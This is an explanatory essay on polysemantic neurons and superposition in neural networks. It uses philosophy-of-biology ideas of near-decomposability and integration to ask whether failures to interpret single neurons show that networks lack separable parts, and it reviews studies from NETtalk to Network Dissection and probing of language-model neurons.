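# Polysemantic neurons and superposition: when a network that seemed to have no separable parts was being examined in the wrong units

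## What it means to say that a network has no separable parts

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Programmers don't write the rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights on the connections between neurons until the outputs are good. Researchers who want to know how the network works therefore have to analyze it after training. The obvious way is to find out what makes each neuron respond.

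Many neurons respond to a puzzling mix of things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Evidence from feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image until it strongly excites a chosen neuron, suggests that these don't share some property that people overlook. The resulting images showed the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtler property common to them.

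A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is equally consistent with two conclusions. One is that the network is integrated. Its organization as a whole determines what each unit does, so no unit has a function that can be described separately. The other is that the neuron is the wrong unit. On that view, the network does have separable parts, but this neuron is not one of them, just as a cubic centimetre cut from the middle of a clock need not be one of the clock's parts. Choosing between these conclusions requires vocabulary from both machine learning and the philosophy of biology, where people have debated the same choice about cells and brains for much longer.

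### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron adds up the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron outputs a single number for a given input, and the list of these numbers for a whole layer is the layer's activation on that input. The activation of a layer of 1,000 neurons can be treated as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The neuron basis describes this point with one coordinate per neuron. The same point can also be described using other axes, just as a surveyor can place a house by its distances north and east of a crossroads or by its distances north-east and south-east.

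A feature is a property that researchers claim the network represents, such as the presence of a curve at some angle. The term is hard to define, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers several working definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then so do arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". Counting only properties that humans can understand excludes those nobody has noticed yet, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding program might have discovered. The paper settles, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. This definition also favours one answer to the question of whether networks have separable parts, because it assumes that the parts would separate cleanly in a large enough network.

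Most work in this area also assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If features with directions W₁, W₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, then the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. A neuron that responds to only one feature is the special case in which that feature's direction lies along the neuron's axis. Whether a direction can count as a part at all is a separate question.

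A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated properties. The qualifier "apparently" is needed because an observer who lacks the right concept will see a mixture where there is a single property. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention of such neurons in machine learning to Nguyen and colleagues, and notes that neuroscientists usually speak of "mixed selectivity". Superposition is one proposed explanation for the observed polysemanticity, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

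Suppose a network represents cats along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and cars along (0.6, −0.8) in a two-dimensional space. The first coordinate rises for both cats and cars, so anyone who inspected it alone would call it polysemantic. Yet the two directions are perpendicular, so measuring along them instead of along the coordinates recovers each feature exactly. If the network also represents dogs in this space, it has no third direction perpendicular to the other two, so a dog in the input will also register as some amount of cat or car. This error is called interference, and only this second arrangement, with more features than dimensions, is superposition. A network can tolerate the error more easily under feature sparsity, which means that few of the possible features are active on any one input.

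Superposition guarantees polysemantic neurons, but a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out. The paper also describes an in-between case in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This is superposition because the neurons represent 200 features in 100 dimensions, even though each feature uses only one neuron.

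Polysemantic neurons make it harder to study a network piece by piece. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

### Why single neurons looked like promising parts

A layer's activation has indefinitely many possible descriptions, so expecting the neuron basis to be the meaningful one requires a reason. Some layers provide one because they apply a ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately and so treats the neuron axes differently from all others. For example, a ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the point by 45 degrees first puts it on the first axis, at about (1.41, 0). The ReLU then leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ, so the neuron axes are not interchangeable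 with rotated ones. Machine-learning researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis.

Giving a feature its own neuron has some advantage in training, because the feature can then have its own threshold, and the nonlinearity can remove small amounts of noise from that neuron without affecting anything else. Elhage and colleagues say a privileged basis is a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but that features often fail to align with neurons even when there is one. They hypothesize that superposition works against this alignment, because a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

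The transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains layers of both sorts. Its MLP layers have a privileged basis because they apply a nonlinearity to each neuron. Its residual stream has none, at least in theory. The stream is a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds its results to, in both cases through ordinary weight matrices. An engineer could apply any invertible transformation to the stream and build its inverse into the weights that read from it. The model would compute exactly the same thing, but every coordinate would have a different meaning. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that coordinates in such a space will look polysemantic even when there are no more features than dimensions.

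Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, start from the finding that some coordinates of the stream stand out in trained models, contrary to the theory. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used procedure for updating weights that rescales its steps separately for each dimension, and confidently rule out layer normalization and the finite precision of computer arithmetic. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, uses a thought experiment to explain why they suspect Adam. If you rotate the space of a network's weights, train the network, and then undo the rotation, plain stochastic gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. However, according to the forum post *Content Based Privilege Transformer Residual Streams*, the effect concerns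 only a handful of coordinates with odd statistics, and having odd statistics is very different from having a single clear meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* cites earlier work that found the stream's coordinates to be polysemantic, as one would expect.

A researcher who inspects the coordinates of the residual stream one by one and finds no clear meanings has learned almost nothing about whether the network has parts. The same result is more informative in an MLP layer, where it is at least reasonable to expect individual neurons to have clear meanings.

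### Nearly decomposable and integrated systems

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, gave the standard account of when a complex system has separable parts. His example was a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out internally within hours, but the whole building takes days to reach one temperature. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (Yang, 2025) restates the idea for networks with weighted links, where the parts are groups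 of points that interact much more strongly within a group than between groups. A troop of baboons is a biological example, because baboons often forage together but each can also forage alone.

Near-decomposability comes in degrees, and nobody can tell in advance how much of it a given system has. Bechtel and Richardson (1993) start from this point in the opening chapters of *Discovering Complexity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* credits the book with the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", the view that much of biology explains by finding parts and their organization. Bechtel and Richardson examine how scientists divide a system's behaviour into component operations (decomposition) and assign those operations to parts of the system (localization). Both strategies assume that the system is at least nearly decomposable, and they hold that scientists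 can judge this assumption only afterwards, by seeing how well models built on it approximate the system's behaviour.

Bechtel and Richardson describe a common path in research. It often starts with simple localization, which credits a whole activity to one component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he assigned articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. When that proves too crude, researchers turn to complex localization, in which several components each do part of the work and pass their results forward. The usual example is Carl Wernicke's 1874 account, which placed different language tasks in different areas of the brain. Sometimes the assumption that results only flow forward turns out to be wrong too. Biochemists in the early twentieth century treated the cell's metabolism as a linear sequence of reactions until they discovered coenzymes, which adjust the breakdown of food to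 the work the cell is doing. Bechtel and Richardson call such a system integrated, meaning that the organization of the whole significantly helps determine what each constituent does.

That definition is broad, and "integrated" has a weak and a strong sense that are easily confused. In the weak sense, the components have their own tasks but interact heavily while performing them. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, uses the word this way. His example is Felleman and van Essen's map of the macaque visual system, which has 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible, most of them two-way. Researchers nonetheless think that different regions handle colour, shape and movement. In the strong sense, no component has a function of its own. Bechtel and Richardson come close to this when they discuss systems whose members have become so dependent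 on one another that none has a function anyone could isolate. They quote the biologist Richard Levins on systems whose subsystems evolved together and are "not even obviously separable".

A weakly integrated network could still be explained component by component, though tracing its many influences would be laborious, whereas a strongly integrated one could not be explained this way at all. Bechtel was responding to psychologists who had inferred something like strong integration from the brain's dense wiring. He seems right that dense wiring supports weak integration but doesn't prove strong integration. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, have had other reasons to expect holism, which concern how such networks represent things more than how densely they are wired.

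Elhage and colleagues also use the word "decomposability", but they mean that an activation divides into features whose meanings do not depend on the values of other features. Their claim is about what a layer represents, while Simon's is about how strongly parts act on one another. A network might have perfectly legible features in every layer even if the computation connecting them was too tangled to separate into parts.

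### What a verdict of integration asserts

Suppose that someone has tried to decompose a network, failed, and announced that it is integrated. The announcement could mean any of three things.

The claim that a network has no separable parts, read as a fact about the system, means that no way of dividing the network would yield parts with functions of their own. Some philosophers make this claim about biology. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. The follow-up chapter, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes the violation to context-dependence and global constraints in most complex biological systems, rather than to the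 network methods that scientists use. Because the claim covers every possible division, inspecting one kind of unit cannot establish it, however thorough the inspection. Its defenders need a general argument, which global constraints might supply.

On a more modest reading, the claim means only that the network has no separable parts among the kinds of unit the investigator was able to consider. Simon's building, for example, is nearly decomposable if we group its cubicles by room. If each unit instead takes one cubicle from every room, heat flows faster between units than within them, and the same building looks thoroughly integrated. Bechtel and Richardson allow for this under the name "false localization": a system may have a component organization other than the one the investigator attributed to it, at the same level or a different one. They distinguish this error from the more radical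 one of looking for components in a system that has none, or next to none.

The claim that a network has no separable parts may also mean only that a method failed to find them. A search can examine the right kind of unit and still miss a decomposition that exists. A method can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that a component has a separate function when it doesn't. In an example that Bechtel and Richardson borrow from the psychologist Richard Gregory, a radio begins to hum when someone removes a resistor, and a careless investigator concludes that the resistor's function was to suppress the hum.

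If a later researcher finds a decomposition that works, the claim that the network as a whole has no separable parts is false. The claim about the old candidate parts can still be true, since neurons do not become monosemantic when someone finds better directions. It also remains true that the earlier method failed, but its failure is no longer much evidence that the network has no separable parts.

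On Bechtel and Richardson's account, a functional unit may be spatially distributed within the system. A unit spread across several hundred neurons would therefore be an acceptable component, and failure to find functions in single neurons, such as the cat-and-car neuron, does not by itself make a network integrated. But localization, as they define it, treats the functions it assigns as real, so the investigator must show by suitable techniques that something in the system performs each of them. This requirement also applies to anyone who replaces neurons with directions, and finding a set of directions that people can easily label does not meet it.

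### Chronology

- 2013: Szegedy and colleagues find single neurons in vision networks no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.
- 2020: Olah and colleagues call polysemantic neurons a major obstacle to explaining networks and suggest superposition as the cause.
- 2022: Elhage and colleagues produce superposition in small networks trained on artificial data.
- 2023: Several groups apply sparse dictionary learning, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fitted set, to language models and report directions that are easier to interpret than neurons.
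- 2026: Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, return to single neurons in language models, sort each one's responses into distinct meanings, and obtain explanations that track its activity better than single-pass explanations do.

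## Arguments from distributed design

Connectionists in the 1980s, who modelled memory, reading and inference with small neural networks, had their own reason to doubt that such systems have separable parts. Training often spread each piece of information over many connections, so no single unit stood for anything in particular. If every connection helps store everything the network has learned, it is hard to see what could count as the part responsible for any one thing.

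Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, turned this thought into an explicit argument, aimed mainly at belief. They argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then beliefs, as ordinary people understand them, don't exist, just as phlogiston doesn't. They took no position on whether memory does work that way. But their argument needs the premise that these networks contain no separate state for each thing they have stored, and we can assess that premise whatever we think about beliefs.

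### A network that stores sixteen propositions

Ramsey and colleagues say that common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete. A person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and one belief can contribute to an inference while another plays no part. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes, correctly, that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which he used.

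They then built a memory for which, they argued, there is no such fact. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It was trained to judge whether each of 16 sentences was true, including "Dogs have fur", "Fish have gills" and "Cats have fins". Eight input units encoded the animal and eight encoded the attribute. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

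Network A uses many of its weights and hidden units to classify any one sentence as true or false, and it uses each of them for other sentences too. No weight or unit is therefore specific to "Dogs have fur." Ramsey and colleagues infer that no distinct state or part of the network represents that proposition, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition played a causal role on a given occasion.

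Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same sentences as Network A plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differ in many places, and none of the differences can be singled out as the new proposition. In a semantic network, an older kind of model, each proposition has its own node with labelled links, so adding a proposition means adding a node. Ramsey and colleagues also argue that countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur while having nothing else in common that connectionist theory could describe and generalize about.

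### The possibility of a hidden code

A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory. Nobody could find the sentence by glancing at the memory, but someone who understood the system could erase it and leave other sentences intact. Critics suggested that Network A might store its propositions in a similarly hidden way. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument against this possibility, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their case. They thought it was up to the critics to show that a hidden code was likely.

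Some critics proposed that a belief is a pattern of activation across the hidden units. The sentence "Dogs have fur" produces the activation (21, 75, 73, 12) on the four hidden units, which is a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues replied that an activation lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, and that a network has only one at a time, whereas people keep thousands of beliefs for years without using them. Other critics proposed that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce a certain activation. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions cannot act separately, whereas Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train can.

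These are good reasons not to identify beliefs with activations, but they don't show that activations have no parts. A feature, as interpretability researchers now use the term, only has to be present while the network processes an input with the relevant property, so a network could compute with separable features even if it doesn't store beliefs separately.

### What shared weights rule out

Shared weights don't imply the absence of discrete states, because a network that can't store each item in its own weight may still store each in its own pattern of weights. Suppose a network with two inputs and one output has to store two memories, producing 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1). Weights of 2 and 1 work, because 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. Both outputs depend on both weights. But (2, 1) is also the sum of (1.5, 1.5), which stores the first memory, and (0.5, −0.5), which stores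 the second. If we subtract the second pattern, the network still produces 3 for the first input but now produces 0 for the second. Both weights have changed, but the network has lost only the second memory.

This subtraction works cleanly because the two inputs are perpendicular and the network is linear. Network A is not linear, and its inputs are not all perpendicular. In the codes for its sixteen sentences, the input units come in pairs that are always on or off together, and the codes span no more than six dimensions. Sixteen inputs cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the same subtraction could not delete one proposition alone from Network A.

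The codes also raise the possibility that Network A doesn't store propositions at all. The attributes of fish (scales, fins and gills) each switch on one pair of input units, while the attributes of dogs and cats each switch on two or three. A sentence is true exactly when the animal and the attribute belong to the same class. Two hidden units would be enough to classify all sixteen sentences, one responding to a mammal with a mammal's attribute and the other to a fish with a fish's attribute. A network that worked this way would also classify "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales" correctly without having been trained on them.

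Only an analysis of the trained weights could show whether Network A learned this rule. If it did, Ramsey and colleagues were right that it has no discrete state for each proposition, but it would still have separable parts. Those parts would correspond to classes of animal, so looking for a separate part for each proposition would miss them.

### Meaning in patterns over units

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had already described how a network's states could be meaningful even if its individual units were not. He called the activities of individual units "subsymbols". They correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use, and a network needs many of them to represent what a traditional model represents with one symbol. Comparing the two kinds of model often requires combining subsymbols into symbols, which means describing the network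 at a higher level.

Describing a network with one number per meaningful pattern of activity, instead of one number per unit, is a change of coordinates. A single number can then represent a property that was spread over every unit.

The new description may still be awkward to compute with, because a nonlinearity such as the ReLU acts on each unit separately and can mix patterns that were separate. Smolensky expected higher-level descriptions to be approximate. A network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, so it might behave roughly as if it followed strict rules, but it would depart from them. He also warned that the high-level properties of connectionist models are quite difficult to analyze.

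Ramsey and colleagues borrowed the word "subsymbolic" from Smolensky and quoted him on how hard it can be to trace a network's error to any particular state. Smolensky supports them less than this suggests, because he treats the meaninglessness of single units as a reason to change the level of description. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan also holds that meaning in distributed networks lies in activation patterns over many units, and she denies that connectionism would show common-sense psychology to be false. She points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary picture of objects either, yet nobody concludes that tables don't exist.

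### What the early analyses recovered

Researchers had begun examining trained networks for such patterns before 1990. The best-known of these networks was NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to turn written English into speech sounds (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce*, 1987). It had 203 input units, which received a window of letters, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 adjustable weights. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* explains that most speech synthesizers of the time had two obvious parts, a set of pronunciation rules and a dictionary of exceptions. But NETtalk handled regular and irregular words with the same weights.

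Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged each hidden unit's activity for each pairing of a letter with a sound, then used cluster analysis to group the pairings that produced similar activity across the layer. The broadest division was between vowels and consonants, so the layer's activity as a whole was ordered, whatever single units were doing. But some such grouping was to be expected, because the network had to produce systematically different outputs for vowels and consonants. Clusters also show only which inputs the network treats alike, and don't identify a component or what it does.

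Sanger's contribution analysis of 1989 came closer to that. Shultz and Elman explain in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* that he multiplied a hidden unit's activation by its weight to an output unit, and chose the sign so that a positive result meant a push towards the correct answer. A unit therefore contributes little if either its activation or its weight is close to zero. Sanger calculated these contributions for a small version of NETtalk and applied principal components analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of measurements varies. The method showed how hidden units shared responsibility for a given output unit, and what a given hidden unit was responsible for. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) still use the idea in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, where they apply sparse autoencoders to the contributions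 of hidden neurons in image classifiers.

Shultz and Elman extended Sanger's method to networks that add hidden units as they learn, and trained three networks on each problem. One problem was to say whether a point lay in either of two opposite quarters of a square. The three networks added different numbers of hidden units and produced different components, but all three made the same distinctions, and the contributions for the 100 training points fell into four clusters of 25, one for each quarter. In every network the hidden units made these distinctions jointly. In three networks trained to tell apart two interlocking spirals, the points that scored highest on the main components also formed a shared shape, an hourglass, though at a different angle in each network.

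These results count against the claim that networks storing the same information share nothing that can be described. They are weaker evidence than they look, because the sign in each contribution depends on the correct answer. The measurements therefore already contain some of the structure that the analysis finds. Shultz and Elman themselves thought this scaling might have obscured how the networks solved the spirals problem.

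A third group found structure in single units. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) trained a network to identify the type of a logical argument and say whether it was valid. They plotted each hidden unit's activation on every problem in the training set. The values fell into distinct bands, almost all of which the researchers could interpret. Berkeley reports in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that the network had become sensitive to an argument's main connective, such as "or" or "if … then", and that many of its rules closely resembled the textbook rules of natural deduction. Looking only at what made a unit respond most strongly would have missed most of this, because the intermediate bands had meanings too.

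However, *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* specifies the method for networks of "value units", which respond most strongly when their total input is close to a particular value and less when it is higher or lower. The bands therefore show that a distributed network can have interpretable units, but they provide little evidence about networks of ordinary units. Berkeley also acknowledges that it was still controversial whether anyone could reliably determine what hidden units detect.

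### Bechtel and Richardson on networks

Bechtel and Richardson discussed networks in the second-last chapter of *Discovering Complexity*, "'Emergent' phenomena in interconnected networks". Bechtel set out his own position in 1997, in reply to theorists who denied that cognitive systems have components. One of them, Timothy van Gelder, had used James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, as his model. The governor's arms swing outwards as the flywheel speeds up, and a linkage then closes the steam valve. A computer program doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with the target and adjust the valve, but the governor has no parts that correspond to these steps.

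Bechtel answered that the governor still has components, since each piece does a job we can state. But those jobs don't match the tasks an outsider would list before opening the machine. The same could be true of Network A, whose designers drew up its list of sixteen propositions.

He also cited an experiment by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto as evidence that networks can divide up their work. Their system contained three small networks and a fourth that decided which of them would respond to each input. The system had to report either the identity of a letter or its location. During training, a network without hidden units came to handle location and one with hidden units came to handle identity, without being assigned these tasks. But the designers had supplied the separate networks, so the experiment shows only that training can distribute tasks among existing parts, which is easier than forming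 parts inside a uniform network.

### Claims of principle and reports of failure

Some of these verdicts were claims about what networks could possibly contain. Guy van Orden and colleagues, for example, inferred holism from dense wiring, the inference that Bechtel rejected. Ramsey and colleagues also made a claim of this kind, but it depends largely on a definition. They restrict their argument to networks in which nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition in the units, weights or biases. It follows almost immediately that such networks have no discrete, localized propositions. The substantive question is whether any given network belongs to this class. They argue that Network A does, but they rely on the invalid step from shared weights and on the fact that nobody had found a hidden code.

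Other researchers reported only that networks were difficult to interpret. Shultz and Elman say that diagrams of a network's weights often revealed little except how complicated the weights were and how much they varied between networks. LibreTexts' *Architectural Connectionism* cites Mozer and Smolensky (1989) for the claim that brains and networks contain only "goo", and replies with examples of networks whose internal structure researchers had interpreted in detail. Such examples are the right kind of reply to a report of failure, but a limited one, because each covers only the network that was analyzed, and even NETtalk had only 80 hidden units.

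## What the study of single neurons showed

The deep networks of the 2010s were much larger than NETtalk, and researchers studied many of them one neuron at a time. They passed thousands of images through a trained network, picked out the few that produced the highest output from a chosen neuron, and looked for something those images had in common. They often found a shared feature. Some neurons in image classifiers seemed to detect table lamps or bicycle wheels, which suggested that the networks had separable parts and that the parts were neurons.

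### Neurons compared with random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether individual neurons were the right units to study. Researchers usually looked for the images that activated a neuron most. Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the images whose activations lay furthest along random directions, each of which mixes all the neurons in random proportions. They used a network that classifies handwritten digits and AlexNet, which classifies photographs.

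The images that most strongly activated random directions looked as coherent as those that most strongly activated neurons. One neuron picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction picked out 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that individual neurons were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and suggested that meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units". They judged the images by eye, without a score, and acknowledged that these images don't explain how a network behaves on other inputs.

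In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how closely single neurons matched human concepts. They assembled images that people had labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Each neuron in the networks they studied applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its responses form a map of the image. For each neuron, they marked the places with the strongest 0.5% of its responses and compared them with the places labelled with each concept. The neuron's score for a concept was the area where the two overlapped divided by the total area covered by either. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if this score exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts it had detectors for.

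They then applied a random rotation to the activations of one AlexNet layer, which replaced its 256 neurons with 256 mixtures of neurons. Rotation loses no information, since the rest of the network can undo it and produce the same outputs. But the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found drops in two more versions of AlexNet. When they retrained the upper layers of one network on rotated activations, it reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when retrained without the rotation.

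These results don't necessarily contradict those of Szegedy and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether the images that most activate a direction resemble one another, while Bau and colleagues asked whether a direction's strong responses across a whole dataset coincide with a labelled concept. Zhou and colleagues describe a mixture of neurons whose top images consistently showed heads, but which matched heads less well over the whole dataset. Coherent top images are probably also easy to get, because similar images tend to produce similar activations. If one image lies far along a direction, images like it usually will too. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that their experience was broadly consistent with both results.

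Network Dissection is the better evidence on whether neuron axes are special, and it indicates that they are. But it doesn't show that most neurons have a single meaning. A score of 0.04 means the overlap is only one twenty-fifth of the combined area, and the method kept only the best-matching concept for each neuron. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could therefore count as a cat detector. The method can also miss neurons that detect something not on its list of concepts.

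Random directions are also a weak baseline. In 256 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/16), so it picks up a little of everything the layer represents. Neurons can easily do better than random directions and still do worse than carefully chosen ones.

The number of interpretable neurons also depends on details of training that have little effect on performance. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activity during training. It was slightly more accurate than the standard version (50.5% against about 50.0%) but had far fewer interpretable neurons. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easy for training to rotate the axes. If so, the features could be just as separable as in the standard version, but fewer of them would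 show up in individual neurons.

### Deleting selective neurons

Knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't tell us whether the network needs it. To investigate this, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, first measured how strongly each neuron favoured one class of image. If a neuron's highest average output for any class is a, and its average output for all other classes is b, its class selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b). A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and a neuron that responds only to dogs scores 1. The researchers then deleted each neuron by fixing its output at zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

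A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by deleting it was 0.095, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. In a network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues inferred that methods focused on highly selective neurons may be misleading.

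A perfect curve detector would have low class selectivity, because curves appear in pictures of many classes. But it would be the kind of part that someone decomposing the network hopes to find. Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure that also credits neurons for information about several classes, and got similar results. But they acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features, and that their results might not apply to it.

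Deleting neurons one at a time can also hide what they do, because if two neurons carry the same information, the network can lose either without much damage. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on correct labels withstood the deletion of many neurons better than networks that had to memorize shuffled labels. This suggests that networks that learn the structure of their data depend less on any particular neuron, not that they have no parts.

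### A car detector among dog detectors

Researchers already knew of neurons with mixed responses. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had described one in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). The images they generated to excite this neuron often showed the same blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues went beyond describing the cat-and-car neuron and used the network's weights to trace how one mixture arose. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no comparable neuron, and the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

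The network had already detected cars separately before mixing them with dogs. Olah and colleagues therefore rejected an explanation that would have made the mixed neurons a sign of integration, namely that the network's ways of detecting cars and dogs were "deeply intertwined" and mixing was hard to avoid. They called the arrangement superposition and proposed that it saves neurons for more important tasks. They argued that a later layer can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

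The argument is convincing for this circuit, but one circuit can't show how common the arrangement is. Olah and colleagues also didn't regard mixed neurons as typical. After what they described as thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believed that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, were understandable. Their best-supported example was a family of curve detectors. They used their understanding of the detectors to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

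### Neurons in language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for similar structure in language models. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations, and limited each probe to a small number of neurons. Limiting a probe to one neuron shows which single neuron is most informative about the property. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports results for more than 100 properties in seven models from the same family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

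Some neurons responded almost only to a particular kind of text, such as French. To test what such a neuron contributed, Gurnee and colleagues fixed its output at zero and measured the change in loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce. In the smallest model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left the loss on other text nearly unchanged. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%, so a neuron can respond quite specifically to French even though the model barely depends on that neuron. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons of this kind and the smallest about 12,000, so other neurons may well perform some of the same function. Gurnee and colleagues also found signs that larger models sometimes divide a general property among several more specific neurons.

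Compound words gave a different result. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and these models receive "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 such compounds and found, for each one, many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from pairs containing only one of its words. But when they ran the models on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, and to some of them more strongly than to the compound.

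The sum of three of these neurons' outputs separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else observed. Suppose, for example, that each neuron outputs 2 for "social security" and 3 for some unrelated phrase, and that each unrelated phrase excites only one of the three. No single neuron can identify "social security", because each responds more strongly to its unrelated phrase. But the sum is 6 for "social security" and only 3 for each unrelated phrase.

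A probe that uses three neurons can also do better than a probe that uses one without any superposition. A model might recognize living female soccer players by combining a neuron for living people, a neuron for women and a neuron for soccer. Each neuron would have one clear meaning, but a probe limited to one of them would still do poorly. Gurnee and colleagues warn that probing alone can't easily separate this case from superposition. The "social security" neurons look more like superposition, because their other responses are unrelated to the compound. But the researchers had to choose that compound in advance, since a probe can only test for a property that someone has already thought of.

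### Whether anyone called deep networks integrated

The researchers' writing doesn't fit well with the story that they found neurons hopelessly mixed, judged deep networks to be integrated, and were later proved wrong by better methods.

Szegedy and colleagues came closest to claiming that a network has no separable parts. If every direction in a layer is equally meaningful, no set of directions is the right way to divide it. But they presented their result as a challenge to the idea that networks separate different factors "across coordinates", meaning across neurons. They didn't argue that no other division could work.

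The other studies offer even less of a verdict. Morcos and colleagues claimed only that class selectivity was a poor predictor of a direction's importance. They stated explicitly that their results didn't mean that all directions were equally important, or that nobody could predict which ones mattered. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune said that their results showed how little was known about hidden neurons in certain layers, and called for more research. Bau and colleagues supported the opposite of integration, the hypothesis that the neuron axes are a meaningful decomposition learned by the network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a later paper from the same line of research, concluded that a classifier's neurons reveal how it breaks down scene recognition into visual concepts.

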